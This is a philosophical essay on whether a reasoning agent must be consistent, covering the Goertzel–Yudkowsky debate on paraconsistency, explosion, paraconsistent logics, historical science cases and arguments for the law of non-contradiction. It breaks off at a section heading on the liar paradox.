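# Must a reasoning agent be consistent, or is consistency only a useful rule of thumb?

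## What does it mean to hold a reasoner to consistency?

A set of statements is consistent if all of them could be true together. Philosophers apply the same test to a reasoner, whether a person or a machine that draws conclusions, by asking whether everything it believes could be true at once. Much of the philosophical tradition treats inconsistency as a defect of reason. Immanuel Kant took logic to teach how people ought to think, rather than how they do think, and Gottlob Frege, one of the founders of modern logic, held that its laws "prescribe universally how one should think if one is to think at all". Both views appear in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normative Status of Logic*. Doubters reply that nobody fully meets this standard, and that meeting it may not be worth the effort. People who design artificial reasoners have to take a position, since they choose what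 the machine does when two of its conclusions conflict.

In October 2004, the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Eliezer Yudkowsky disagreed about consistency on the SL4 mailing list. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Re: A difficulty with AI reflectivity*, quoted Goertzel's argument and answered it. The thread concerned the Gödel Machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites its own code only after proving, from built-in axioms, that the rewrite raises its expected utility (how well it would do by its own goals, averaged over the possible outcomes). Wei Dai remarked that such a program would probably miss many improvements because it could not prove them from its axioms. Goertzel agreed, but wrote that a "paraconsistent / inconsistent AI system" does not have this limitation, since chance or contact with the external world can push it into states of mind that nobody could predict from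 its initial axioms. He granted that this brings "significant and obvious risks".

In his reply, Yudkowsky distinguished paraconsistency from inconsistency, which Goertzel had joined with a slash. He defined a paraconsistent system as one that can prove a contradiction without going on to prove everything. He wanted an AI to have that property for safety, and observed that people already have it, since it does not seem to follow from 2 + 2 = 5 that Gertrude Stein is Queen of England. But he thought inconsistency should "always indicate a mistake of some kind", and he could think of no situation in which a sane AI ought to believe both P and not-P. Goertzel hoped that inconsistency would let a system prove more, but Yudkowsky did not count proving more statements as a gain. An inconsistent logic can easily prove that the standard axioms of arithmetic are free of contradiction, but it can prove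 any number of idle claims just as easily, so the proof gives no reason to prefer one conclusion to another. He would call inconsistency a power only if someone showed that it leads preferentially to things that are useful or true.

### Consistency, contradiction and coherence

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) gives the example of someone who believes that she is a great cook, that great cooks never overcook eggs, and that she has overcooked the eggs. Any two of these beliefs could be true together, but all three could not. The inconsistency therefore belongs to the set, and logic alone does not determine which belief is at fault. She can restore consistency by giving up any one of them.

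A contradiction is narrower than an inconsistency. It is a statement together with its negation, p and not-p. The cook's three beliefs contain no contradiction until she infers from the first two that she has never overcooked eggs, which contradicts her memory. That inference is short, but deriving a contradiction from several hundred beliefs may take a long and difficult proof, so a reasoner could pass Yudkowsky's test of never believing both p and not-p outright and still be inconsistent.

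A person can also be consistent without drawing every conclusion that follows from her beliefs. If the cook believed only that she is a great cook and that great cooks never overcook eggs, and had no opinion about whether she had ever overcooked any, she would have missed an obvious conclusion, but her beliefs could all be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists two principles that people tend to confuse. The first is that a person ought to believe whatever her beliefs imply, and the second is that she ought to avoid having inconsistent beliefs. This report is about the second, though the first implies it under some standard assumptions.

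Coherence is the wider notion of attitudes fitting together, and it covers attitudes that are neither true nor false, such as intentions and preferences. Someone is incoherent if she intends to shop for groceries today, believes that this requires getting on her bike now, and does not intend to get on her bike, even though her belief may be true. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A is also incoherent. Degrees of belief, which philosophers call credences and write as numbers from 0 to 1, can be incoherent too. For example, credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.41 in no rain add up to 1.01, but probability theory requires them to sum to 1. Many writers use "consistent" for all of this. Yudkowsky (2005) was talking about coherence in this wider sense when, in *Re: Hempel's Paradox*, he told Goertzel that proofs show why one must follow probability theory "in order to be consistent", and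 turned to the odds at which a system would buy gambles.

Johnston (2022), in *Contradictions and the structure of reasoning*, distinguishes inconsistency from a change of mind: inconsistency requires holding the conflicting beliefs at the same time. Her example of a change of mind is a person who says in spring that lichen is a moss and in autumn that it is not, and who has probably just learned something. She contrasts this with an incident that the philosopher Tamar Gendler reported about herself. Gendler borrowed money from a friend because she had forgotten her wallet at a conference, then looked for her wallet to put the money in. On the natural reading, she briefly believed both that she had the wallet with her and that she did not.

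Saying something is also different from believing it. Johnston imagines telling a friend who is afraid of fungus that lichen is a moss, so that the friend will come hiking, while telling somebody else the truth. Her beliefs stay consistent even though her assertions conflict. Assuming something is even further from believing it. A mathematician who wants to prove a statement will often suppose that it is false and derive a contradiction. She has to understand the contradiction to follow her own proof, but she believes neither it nor the supposition. Leech (2017), in *The Normativity of Kant's Logical Laws*, makes a related point about Kant's pairs of arguments for opposite conclusions, such as that the world is finite and that it is infinite. A reader has to be able to think both conclusions together to see why Kant rejects the assumption behind them, that the world has a determinate extent.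 Entertaining a contradiction is thus an ordinary part of reasoning, and the dispute is about whether anyone may believe one.

Philosophers now call the cook's kind of trouble structural. Structural rationality means having attitudes that cohere with one another, whatever the reasons for each, while substantive rationality means responding correctly to one's reasons and evidence. A believer in astrology may have perfectly coherent beliefs and still be substantively irrational, because the evidence for astrology is bad. A structural fault can be seen without looking at the evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Ravi, who believes that all taxes are illegitimate and also that income taxes are legitimate. A left-liberal and an anarcho-capitalist will disagree about which of these beliefs has good reasons behind it, and a person with no politics may have no opinion,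 but all of them can see that the two beliefs do not fit together. Philosophers dispute whether this misfit is a fault in its own right or only a sign that one of the beliefs lacks support.

### Principle, norm or rule of thumb

If consistency matters to a reasoner, it could matter in different ways. We can distinguish them most quickly by asking what an inconsistency would amount to.

A constitutive principle of reasoning would be one that something must largely satisfy to count as a believer or reasoner at all. The rules of chess work this way. A player who moves a bishop like a knight, and takes the move back when her opponent objects, is still playing chess, but someone who moves the pieces however she likes and ignores every objection is not. If consistency is a constitutive principle, a reasoner can similarly have an isolated inconsistency. But something that was inconsistent throughout,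 and had no tendency to correct this when somebody pointed it out, would not count as a reasoner, even a bad one.

A norm is a standard that a reasoner can break and deserve criticism for breaking. The usual comparison is with traffic law, since a man who drives recklessly is still driving and is at fault for how he does it. If consistency is a norm, then the cook with her three beliefs is still a reasoner, but something is wrong with her beliefs, and we may fairly tell her so even if she has never heard of the norm. Leech borrows a distinction from the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars between rules of action, which an agent can follow only if she has the concepts they use, and rules of criticism, which set a standard for how things ought to be whether or not the thing being judged understands it. If the laws of logic were rules of action, they would apply only to students of logic, which Leech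 thinks would be rather unfair to everyone else.

The same standard can play both parts. A footballer who punches the ball towards the goal is still playing football, because the punch counts as a foul. If nobody on the field treated handling the ball as wrong, they would be playing some other game. Leech calls such rules constitutive norms, and reads Kant's laws of logic as norms of this kind. On her reading, a thought may break the laws but must be open to assessment by them. This is a little weaker than the principle just described, since anyone whose thoughts can be assessed by logic counts as a thinker, however often those thoughts fail.

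Consistency is a much weaker requirement if it is only a heuristic. Gigerenzer and Gaissmaier (2011), in *Heuristic decision making*, define heuristics as efficient cognitive processes that ignore part of the information, and add that how well they work in an uncertain world is an empirical question. Chess players, for example, learn to castle early because it is usually a good move and saves a lot of calculation, but a player who keeps her king in the centre because the position requires it has done nothing wrong. To treat consistency as a heuristic is to remove clashes among one's beliefs because doing so usually serves some further goal, such as having true beliefs or acting well, and to stop where it does not. Inconsistency would then be a mistake only where removing it would have served that goal, and it would also be a mistake to follow the rule where doing so does not help.

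It is easy to confuse a heuristic with a norm that can be outweighed, because both allow justified inconsistency. Someone who breaks a promise in order to drive a neighbour to hospital does the right thing, but she still owes an explanation because she still had a reason to keep the promise. An outweighed norm likewise remains a reason to act as it requires. The only reason to follow a heuristic is the results it brings. So people who agree that a reasoner may sometimes set consistency aside may have quite different ideas of what is lost when she does.

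### What "equally valid" could mean

The suggestion that inconsistency is just as valid a standard as consistency is ambiguous in a similar way. On the most literal reading, a reasoner ought to hold contradictions, and one who believed p without also believing not-p would have fallen short. On a looser reading, a reasoner may hold any contradictions it likes, or none. On a third reading, toleration, a reasoner may leave an inconsistency in place when the drawbacks of removing it are too great.

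A little notation shows how far apart these are. Let *b* stand for what a reasoner gains by removing some inconsistency from its beliefs, and *c* for what the removal costs in time, effort and useful information. Toleration is the policy of removing the inconsistency when *b* is greater than *c* and otherwise leaving it alone. Throughout, *b* is positive. If the removal cost nothing the reasoner would always carry it out, and that is just what it is to prefer consistency. For those who grant a free permission *b* is zero, so that even a costless repair would have no point, and for those who make contradiction a duty it is negative. (A defender of consistency as a strict norm, or as a constitutive principle, would object to putting a price on it at all.)

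Arnon Avron, a logician and computer scientist quoted in Slater's *Paraconsistent logic and computer science* (2007), observed that a database usually draws on several sources and may therefore contain contradictions. Even someone who thinks consistency should eventually be restored must accept that doing so reliably takes time, and that the database has to keep answering questions meanwhile. Johnston imagines picking up some inconsistent beliefs about welding technique from a lecture and never thinking about welding again. She thinks sorting them out would not be worth the effort, but that some inconsistencies must be resolved before a person can reason further or make a decision.

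Yudkowsky could accept both cases, since a mistake that is not worth correcting is still a mistake. Goertzel has never needed the more extreme readings. In his later essay *Paraconsistent Interzones*, he calls consistency valuable because it reduces the possibilities that a mind with limited resources has to consider, and he asks for room for limited inconsistency alongside it. His 2004 message went somewhat beyond tolerating inconsistency, because he credited it with helping a reasoner escape its starting axioms, whereas Avron and Johnston discuss only the drawbacks of removing it. Yudkowsky asked for a demonstration of that benefit.

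A reasoner can tolerate contradictions, however, only if they have little effect on the rest of its reasoning. Classical logic doesn't guarantee this, because in it a single contradiction implies every statement. Avron's database could therefore keep running only with a method of inference that tolerates contradictions.

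## Does one contradiction ruin everything else a reasoner believes?

Explosion is the logical rule that a contradiction implies every statement. Its usual proof has four lines. Suppose a hospital's database combines records from two clinics and contains both p, "the patient is allergic to penicillin", and not-p. Let q be any other statement, such as "the pharmacy is on fire".

1. p. (The first clinic's record.)
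2. not-p. (The second clinic's record.)
3. p or q. (From line 1, by addition. If p is true, then "p or q" is true whatever q happens to be.)
4. q. (From lines 2 and 3, by disjunctive syllogism. If at least one of two statements is true and the first is not, the second must be.)

The proof works for any q, so it also proves that the pharmacy is not on fire. Both rules seem harmless. People use disjunctive syllogism when they reason that their keys are in the coat or the car, and aren't in the coat, so they must be in the car. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* (1996) credits the proof to William of Soissons, a twelfth-century logician. Nobody in antiquity seems to have accepted explosion, and it became standard only when logic became mathematical in the late nineteenth century.

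The same result follows from the usual definition of implication, on which premises imply a conclusion if they cannot all be true while the conclusion is false. Since p and not-p cannot both be true, they cannot both be true while q is false, so they imply q. Anyone who rejects explosion must therefore find fault with one of the four lines and also change either this definition or what counts as a possible case.

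Pinto (1995), in *Inconsistency, Rationality and Relativism*, sets out an argument that this piece of logic threatens reasoners. A person is committed to whatever her beliefs imply, even if she has not noticed the implication. Inconsistent beliefs imply everything, so a person who holds them is committed to everything and has no right to refuse any claim put to her. If the argument is sound, inconsistency is much worse than an ordinary mistake, because a single lapse on any subject would leave a person with no grounds for denying anything.

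### Implication and inference

Gilbert Harman gave the classic reply in *Logic and Reasoning* (1984) and developed it in *Change in View* (1986). He thought that arguments of this kind confuse implication with inference. Implication is a relation between statements, and logic studies it. Inference belongs to reasoning, which Harman describes as a procedure for revising one's beliefs, and this can involve dropping beliefs as well as adding them.

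Suppose a woman believes that the corner shop is open whenever its lights are on. She sees that the lights are on, tries the door and finds it locked. Her two beliefs about the lights imply that the shop is open, but she would be foolish to infer that it is. She should instead stop believing that the lights are a reliable sign. The advice "if you believe the premises, believe the conclusion" therefore has many exceptions, even though the implication itself has none.

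Likewise, the four lines show that the hospital's two records, p and not-p, together imply that the pharmacy is on fire, but not that a doctor who has read both should call the fire brigade. She can find out which record is wrong and discard it. If she cannot tell, or has no time to find out, Harman thinks she may have to live with the contradiction while keeping it fairly isolated from her other beliefs. He thinks most ordinary people should take this attitude towards many paradoxes.

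Harman also points out that nobody should try to believe everything that follows from her beliefs, even when they are consistent. The mind is finite, and filling it with trivial consequences would waste time. He distinguishes explicit beliefs from implicit ones, such as the belief that 10,001 + 1 = 10,002, which most people hold without having considered it. Only explicit beliefs take up room. This affects line 3 of the proof in particular. A doctor who believes that her patient is allergic to penicillin has no reason to add the belief that either the patient is allergic or the pharmacy is on fire, or to add a similar belief for every other unrelated claim. Harman does connect implication loosely with reasoning in *Change in View*, where he says that the fact that one's beliefs immediately imply something can be a reason to believe it.

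Pinto also accepts that people aren't committed to everything their beliefs imply, and he has a separate argument for it. In classical logic, every necessary truth follows from any premises. If people were committed to everything their beliefs imply, everyone would be committed to every theorem of mathematics, and a mathematician who withheld judgement on an unproved theorem would be at fault. Pinto therefore proposes that a person is committed only to the conclusions of inferences she ought to accept, and he sees no reason why she should accept inferences from premises that cannot all be true. He thinks inconsistent beliefs are a problem only because at least one of them must be false.

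Some logicians have run the argument in the opposite direction. People with inconsistent beliefs plainly may not believe whatever they please, so, these logicians say, the correct logic cannot include explosion. Steinberger (2016), in *Explosion and the normativity of logic*, examined many versions of this argument. Each needs a principle that links what follows from a person's beliefs to what she ought to believe, and he concluded that every candidate is either too strong to be plausible or too weak to cause trouble for explosion. Pinder (2017), in *A normative argument against explosion*, defended one version against him. It rests on three claims that conflict:

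- People have some reason, though other considerations may defeat it, to believe anything that follows from their beliefs.
- There are statements that a person with inconsistent beliefs has no reason at all to believe.
- Inconsistent beliefs imply every statement.

Pinder gives up the last of these, explosion. Sgaravatti (2025), in *Explosion and Reasoning*, questions the claim about reasons. Every statement implies itself, so the claim would give people a reason to believe anything they already believe. It would also give them reasons to believe consequences they could never work out. Even if the claim is true, he argues, the reasons that an inconsistency produces are "inert", because basing a belief on them can never justify it. On his view, someone with inconsistent beliefs could have a reason to believe that the moon is made of cheese, but that reason could not justify the belief.

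I think Harman and Sgaravatti have the better argument when the reasoner is a person, but their reply works best for a reasoner who notices the contradiction. Sgaravatti recalls that Ludwig Wittgenstein, in his lectures on the foundations of mathematics, recommended not drawing any conclusions from a contradiction. Alan Turing answered that one could obey this rule and still reach any conclusion one liked without going through the contradiction. Sgaravatti suggests the better rule of drawing from an inconsistent set only those conclusions that some consistent part of it would support. But to follow this rule, a reasoner has to know which parts are consistent.

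That is a serious problem for a machine. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, no general algorithm can detect every logical falsehood, so a large database may contain contradictions that nobody has found. A doctor who reads the four-line proof will reject its absurd conclusion. A program that applies classical rules to its stored statements and reports the results has no comparable safeguard, so a hidden contradiction can lead it to give users spurious answers. Its designers must either write separate rules about which inferences it should draw, as Harman's distinction allows, or give it a logic in which the proof fails.

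### The Logic of Paradox

Graham Priest's Logic of Paradox, published in 1979, is one of the simplest paraconsistent logics. Florencio Asenjo had proposed the same approach in his doctoral dissertation in the 1950s. In classical logic, every statement is either true or false, and never both. Priest adds a third value, "both".

Negation still turns true into false and false into true, and it leaves "both" unchanged. True ranks highest, then both, then false. "p or q" takes the higher of the values of p and q, and "p and q" takes the lower. A statement counts as acceptable if its value is true or both, because in either case it is at least true. An argument is valid if no assignment of values makes all its premises acceptable and its conclusion unacceptable.

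Now let p be both and q be false, and go through the proof again.

| Line | Statement | Value | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | p | both | yes |
| 2 | not-p | both | yes |
| 3 | p or q | both | yes |
| 4 | q | false | no |

The premises are acceptable and the conclusion is not, so explosion is invalid. Addition is still valid, since "p or q" can never have a lower value than p. The table shows that the proof fails between lines 3 and 4, so disjunctive syllogism is invalid too. Ordinarily not-p rules out p, so if "p or q" is true, q must be true. But when p is both, not-p is acceptable without ruling out p, and "p or q" can be acceptable because p is, even if q is not. A group of logicians in Cologne objected to the same step in the late fifteenth century.

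Losing disjunctive syllogism is a serious drawback, because without it the owner of the keys cannot conclude that they are in the car. Modus ponens, the rule that takes us from p and "if p then q" to q, also fails if "if p then q" means "not-p or q", as it does in elementary logic. With the values in the table, p is both true and false, and so is "not-p or q", but q is only false. Paraconsistent logicians have put much effort into finding another kind of "if" for which modus ponens works.

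Beall (2013) argues in *Free of Detachment* that we can manage without one, starting from Harman's distinction. In the Logic of Paradox, the premises about the keys do not imply that they are in the car. They imply only that either the keys are in the car or they both are and are not in the coat. The owner rejects the second possibility and looks in the car. Beall thinks people have always done this when they seemed to be applying a rule of logic. Given a choice between a sensible conclusion and a contradiction, they rejected the contradiction on general grounds of rationality.

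He cites a result that extends this to every argument in the basic logic. An argument is classically valid exactly when, in the Logic of Paradox, its premises imply that either the conclusion holds or at least one of the simple statements in the premises is both true and false. Someone who is willing to dismiss the second alternative can therefore reason exactly as a classical logician does. That removes most of the practical cost, but it also means that the user of a paraconsistent logic leans on a presumption against contradictions nearly every time she draws an everyday conclusion. (Some paraconsistent logics build such a presumption into their rules.)

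Priest thinks that some contradictions are true, a view known as dialetheism, but one can use the value "both" without sharing that view. The logician Nuel Belnap suggested that a computer could use such values to keep track of what people have told it. In the hospital, "both" would mean that one clinic reported an allergy and another reported none, even though the patient either has the allergy or doesn't.

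Philosophers disagree about whether to combine Harman's reply with a change of logic. If logic alone never requires anyone to infer anything, explosion does no direct harm to reasoners, and one of the main reasons to replace classical logic disappears. The logician Koji Tanaka argues that anyone who rejects explosion should for that reason reject Harman's separation of logic from reasoning. Beall accepts both the separation and the new logic, because he bases his case for the logic on paradoxes about truth rather than on worries about what people with inconsistent beliefs should infer.

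### The early calculus

Scientists have sometimes worked for years with assumptions that appear to conflict, so their practice is a good test of these ideas. To find the rate at which x² changes in Gottfried Leibniz's calculus, one increases x by an infinitely small amount dx. The square grows by (x + dx)² − x² = 2x·dx + dx², and dividing by dx gives 2x + dx. Since dx is negligible, one drops it and gets the correct answer, 2x.

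The division makes sense only if dx is not zero, while the last step seems to treat dx as zero. Anyone who used both assumptions freely could prove absurdities with school algebra. Assume first that dx is zero, so that 1·dx = 2·dx, because both sides are zero. Then assume that dx is not zero and divide both sides by it, which gives 1 = 2. Turing had this sort of derivation in mind, since no line of it has the form "p and not-p". Yet mathematicians used the calculus successfully for well over a century without concluding that 1 = 2.

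The Logic of Paradox doesn't explain very well how early calculus worked while treating dx as both zero and not zero. Suppose the rule for division is "either dx is zero, or we may cancel it". To use it, we must infer "we may cancel it" from "dx is not zero". That inference is a disjunctive syllogism, which fails in this logic when "dx is zero" is both true and false. The logic therefore blocks the useful division along with the proof that 1 = 2.

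In 2004 Priest and the philosopher Bryson Brown proposed a different method, which they called chunk and permeate. It divides the assumptions into consistent groups, or chunks, and allows full classical logic inside each one. In the first chunk dx is not zero, and ordinary algebra gives 2x + dx as the rate of change. That equation may pass into a second chunk, where dx is zero and the answer becomes 2x. The statement that dx is not zero must stay in the first chunk, so neither chunk contains a contradiction. In the general version, one draws all the classical consequences of each chunk, passes between chunks whatever the rules permit, and repeats. The conclusions of the theory are the statements that build up in one chosen chunk.

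The method's success depends on which results may pass between chunks. If "dx is not zero" could pass along with the equation, the second chunk would explode. The formal method does not by itself determine what to block, so whoever uses it needs to know enough mathematics to tell which results are safe to pass on.

### Bohr's atom

Philosophers discuss Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the hydrogen atom even more often. Bohr used ordinary mechanics and the law of electrical attraction to work out the orbits of an electron around the nucleus and their energies. He then added the quantum postulates that only certain orbits are possible, that the electron gives off no radiation while it stays in one, and that when it drops to a lower orbit it emits light whose frequency is the difference in energy divided by Planck's constant. A drop from the third orbit to the second releases about 1.9 electronvolts,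 which corresponds to the red line that physicists had long observed in the light from hydrogen.

According to classical electrodynamics, however, any accelerating charge radiates, and an orbiting electron is always accelerating because its direction keeps changing. It should lose energy and spiral inwards, hitting the nucleus in a matter of nanoseconds according to the University of Toronto's physics notes. Bohr acknowledged the conflict, remarking that his assumption about radiation was "in obvious contrast to the ordinary ideas of electrodynamics" but seemed necessary to account for the experimental facts (quoted in ChemTeam's *The Bohr Model of the Atom*).

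The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses Bohr's model of the atom to argue for paraconsistent logic. It treats Maxwell's equations, the core of classical electrodynamics, as an integral part of the model, which makes the model inconsistent. Physicists did not infer just anything about electrons from it, and they would have been wrong to do so, so their reasoning was arguably paraconsistent. But the fact that they did not infer everything is not enough to show this. If Harman is right, physicists with a classical logic would not have inferred everything either, since nobody infers everything that her beliefs imply.

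Brown had offered a more detailed account in the early 1990s. He noticed that Bohr kept two contexts apart, one for classical physics and one for the quantum postulates, and he described this with a logic by Peter Schotch and Ray Jennings. They measure how inconsistent a set of statements is by the smallest number of consistent groups it can be divided into. For p and not-p, the number is two. A conclusion follows from the set if every way of dividing it into that many groups leaves at least one group that classically implies the conclusion. No group contains both p and not-p, so the fire in the pharmacy never follows. Even when two statements each follow separately, the statement that joins them with "and" may not. Brown thought that joining them was a substantial step for physicists to judge case by case.

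Bohr did sometimes carry results across the boundary. His correspondence principle linked the frequency of the light an atom emits to the frequency at which the electron orbits in the classical picture. Chunk and permeate explicitly allows such transfers, and Brown and Priest (2015), in *Chunk and permeate II*, apply it to the hydrogen atom. They acknowledge that calling Bohr's model inconsistent is controversial.

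The rival reading, which the philosopher Peter Vickers defended in his 2013 book *Understanding Inconsistent Science*, is that nobody believed the whole inconsistent set. Bohr said openly that classical electrodynamics did not hold for an electron in one of the permitted orbits. He used the law of electrical attraction without accepting that every accelerating charge radiates, and what he accepted may well have been consistent. Vickers is equally doubtful that people who used the early calculus believed a contradiction, since a person can follow instructions for calculating without believing that dx both is and is not zero.

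John Norton reached a similar conclusion about an earlier piece of quantum theory. Deriving Max Planck's law for the radiation from hot bodies seemed to require oscillators whose energies were both continuous and restricted to certain values. In 1987 Norton showed that a part of the theory without this conflict is enough to derive the law. In later work on Newtonian gravitation, he argued that physicists keep contradictions under control by thinking about the content of their theories, and need no special logic.

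In 1988, Joel Smith proposed that the physicists were instead committed to a consistent theory that nobody had yet found, on which the classical description holds under some unknown condition and the quantum description holds otherwise. This explains why Einstein was dissatisfied with Planck's derivation and looked for a new one whose classical ingredients had independent support. It explains less well why anyone could use classical and quantum results together, since only one of the two descriptions would apply in any given case. Brown's account does explain how the physicists combined these results, but a logic that only stops an inconsistency from growing gives them no reason to get rid of it.

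Brown answers that the physicists accepted the inconsistent theory as the best means to their scientific aims at the time, without taking it to be the true theory of the world. I find this plausible, but Brown thereby concedes most of what Vickers wants. If accepting a theory in this sense is different from believing it, Bohr's atom shows physicists working with conflicting assumptions but gives little support to the idea that a reasoner may believe a contradiction.

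Bohr's model is also the closest example here of the benefit that Goertzel claimed for inconsistency, since nobody could have derived the quantum postulates from classical physics. But Bohr derived the red line by deciding which parts of classical physics to trust and where to stop using them, and the contradiction itself contributed nothing to the derivation. If he had applied all of classical electrodynamics and all of his postulates to the same electron, with no restriction on how he combined them, he could have derived any colour.

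## Can inconsistency stand on equal terms with consistency?

A doctor who puts up with two conflicting records would still like to know which one is right. Someone might answer that this is only a preference, and that a reasoner without it would be no worse. On this view, which we can call parity, consistency and inconsistency are two standards a reasoner could adopt, and neither outranks the other. The argument for parity has three steps.

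1. Every argument for consistency already assumes consistency.
2. A circular defence gives no support to what it defends.
3. So nothing supports consistency over inconsistency, and neither can claim priority.

*The Law of Non-Contradiction* (Priest, Beall and Armour-Garb 2004) collects essays for and against the law that no contradiction is true. Priest's own essay gives examples that support step 1. One common argument for the law starts from the claim that "not-p" is true exactly when p is not true. If p and not-p were both true, p would be both true and not true, which is impossible. Priest objects that the only reason to call this impossible is that it is a contradiction, so the argument assumes what it was meant to establish.

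Other arguments for the law are not circular in this way. One can argue from experience that Socrates is never both seated and not seated, that Brisbane is in Australia and not also outside it, and that the same holds for almost everything anyone has checked. Priest objects that the sample is poor. For a long time people thought that a whole must be larger than any of its parts. They knew that there seem to be as many even numbers as whole numbers, but they took this to show that infinity makes no sense. In the nineteenth century mathematicians accepted that infinite collections behave this way and that the old principle holds only for finite ones. Sentences that appear to be both true and false may likewise be real exceptions that people have set aside. Step 1 is therefore false as it stands, though it may well be true of any argument that would establish the law without exceptions.

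### Aristotle's opponent

In the fourth century BC, Aristotle accepted in *Metaphysics* that nobody can prove the law of non-contradiction from something more basic. He wrote that demanding a proof of everything leads to an infinite regress, and that people who want a proof of this principle could not name a more self-evident one. But he thought one can "demonstrate negatively" against an opponent of the law if the opponent "will only say something". An opponent who says nothing is "no better than a vegetable", he wrote, and gives others nothing to answer.

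Suppose an opponent of the law of non-contradiction says "man" and means a two-footed animal. He has then excluded something, because if the word applied equally to whatever is not a two-footed animal, he would not have told anyone what he was talking about. Aristotle thought the law's defender could rely on this without begging the question, because the opponent supplied the assumption himself by speaking.

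The same argument applies to someone who defends parity. When she says that neither standard has priority, she presumably means that people who give priority to consistency are wrong. If she is equally willing to say that consistency does have priority, they can accept her second statement and don't need to argue further.

Priest objects that Aristotle repeatedly moves from "some" to "all". Someone who thinks that one peculiar sentence and its negation are both true can still mean something definite by all her other words. Some meaningful sentences also exclude nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dialetheism* (1998) gives the example "Everything is true", which implies every statement and so rules none out. People understand it, and nearly all think it is false. Aristotle's argument therefore does not show that every contradiction is false. It is more effective against parity,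 because parity is a claim about reasoning in general, and a speaker who never excluded anything could not disagree with anyone.

### Rules and premises

Lewis Carroll published a short dialogue in 1895 that bears on step 2. Achilles wants the Tortoise to accept a simple proof. The Tortoise grants that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and that two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing, but he does not yet grant that the two sides are equal to each other. Achilles replies that if the two premises are true, the conclusion must be true. The Tortoise asks him to write this down as a third premise and accepts it, but says he has not yet accepted that if all three premises are true, the conclusion must be true. Achilles has to keep adding premises in this way, and months later he is still writing them down.

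The usual moral is that a rule of inference does something that no additional premise can do. A reasoner who refuses to use any rule until someone has argued for it will never use one, because the argument must also use a rule. Memory raises a similar problem, since nobody can test whether it is reliable without remembering the results of earlier tests. If a circular defence left a standard no better off than its opposite, memory would be no better than guessing. The argument that inconsistency stands on equal terms with consistency would fail too, because it also relies on a rule of inference that people can defend only by reasoning.

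It doesn't follow that circular defences are worth much, since a fortune-teller could use her cards to defend trusting the cards. So step 2 is about right. The mistake is in step 3, which treats the lack of an independent argument for consistency as a reason to rank it equal with inconsistency. That would follow only if a standard's authority could come only from independent argument. But then no rule of reasoning would have any authority, so consistency would have none for inconsistency to match.

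The philosopher David Lewis refused to debate the law of non-contradiction. Beall and Priest had asked him to contribute to their collection, and they printed the letters in which he declined. He wrote that a debate needs common ground, and that neither side may use the principles in dispute. He thought the remaining principles were so much less certain than the law itself that it hardly mattered whether they could be used to defend it. Priest thinks the law rests only on dogma, and Lewis's letter is unlikely to change his mind. Lewis gives people who are already certain of the law a good reason to stay certain, but he gives undecided people no reason to accept it.

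Michael Resnik, another contributor to the collection by Priest and colleagues, expects this kind of deadlock, in which an argument that looks perfectly good to one side seems to the other to beg the question or commit an obvious fallacy. He also discusses Stewart Shapiro's puzzle about changing one's logic. To decide whether a new logic is an improvement, we must work out its consequences, and we need some logic to do that. Resnik answers that a person may be able to keep part of her logic fixed while she revises another part. Logicians start from arguments that they accept or reject, build a theory to fit, and adjust the theory and their judgements until the two agree.

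Resnik even denies that there are facts about what counts as a logical truth, a view that should appeal to defenders of parity. But he still thinks people argue for changes in method by weighing one norm or goal against another. Physicists, for example, gave up the demand that theories be deterministic because it stood in the way of quantum mechanics. If standards of reasoning are compared this way, it matters how well each serves the purposes people reason for.

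### What an inconsistent reasoner gives up

As Pinto pointed out, an inconsistent set of beliefs must contain a falsehood, while a consistent set may contain none. If someone believes both that the museum opens at nine and that it does not, one of those beliefs is false whatever the museum's hours are.

This argument holds even in Priest's Logic of Paradox, so it does not take the law for granted. If p has the value "both", then p is false as well as true, and so is not-p. If p is only true, not-p is false. In every case at least one of the two is false, and the same is true of larger inconsistent sets. Priest departs from tradition in thinking that a false statement may also be true, and therefore worth believing.

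A defender of parity can reply that the person who believes both things about the museum is also certain to have a *true* belief, while a person who picks a single answer may not have one. William James wrote in the 1890s that anyone who wants knowledge has two aims, to believe truths and to avoid errors, and that these can conflict. Holding contradictory beliefs serves the first aim well and the second badly, while suspending judgement does the reverse.

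The trouble with the reply is that this true belief came too cheaply. She would have had it whatever the opening hours were and without looking at the sign, so it tells her nothing about when to leave the house. (Consistent people also have false beliefs, of course, and the paradox of the preface raises the question of whether someone may keep a set of beliefs that she knows cannot all be true.)

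Now suppose she extends the policy to every subject and accepts every contradiction. She is then a trivialist, someone who believes every statement is true. This follows even without explosion, because for any statement q, she accepts "q and not-q" and can infer q from it.

A trivialist has no use for evidence, since no discovery could add to her beliefs or make them conflict more than they already do. She also has no basis for action. Aristotle asked why a man who thinks this way walks to Megara when he believes he should, instead of staying at home, and why he avoids walking over a precipice. His behaviour shows that he does not think falling is both good and not good. Avicenna, the medieval philosopher, suggested beating anyone who denies the law of non-contradiction until he admits that pain and the absence of pain are different.

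Priest makes the point about action more precise. He argues that nobody can intend to bring something about while believing that it is already so, and a trivialist believes that everything is already so. Paul Kabay, who wrote a doctoral thesis defending trivialism, accepts this consequence and describes a trivialist as entirely at rest, unable to eat, preach or walk around. This description may be consistent, but it hardly fits someone who reasons by a different standard.

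Hilary Putnam looked for the minimum that any reasoner must accept. In the 1960s he had argued that experience might lead people to revise logic, as it had led them to revise geometry, but in 1978 he defended one principle as beyond revision: not every statement is both true and false. A theory implying that every statement is both true and false would contain each of its predictions along with that prediction's negation, so no observation could count for or against it. Putnam's principle is far weaker than the law of non-contradiction, because it allows many true contradictions as long as at least one statement is not both true and false. But it still defeats the version of parity on which a reasoner might as well accept every contradiction.

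A defender of parity might retreat to the milder view that a reasoner may hold whichever contradictions she likes. She avoids trivialism as long as she doesn't like all of them and her logic keeps the rest from following. If she has no grounds for choosing among them, her contradictory beliefs are no better than any other beliefs that people adopt on a whim. If she accepts only the contradictions that the evidence supports, she is no longer indifferent between consistency and inconsistency, and she shares the position of the philosophers who take true contradictions most seriously.

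### The liar

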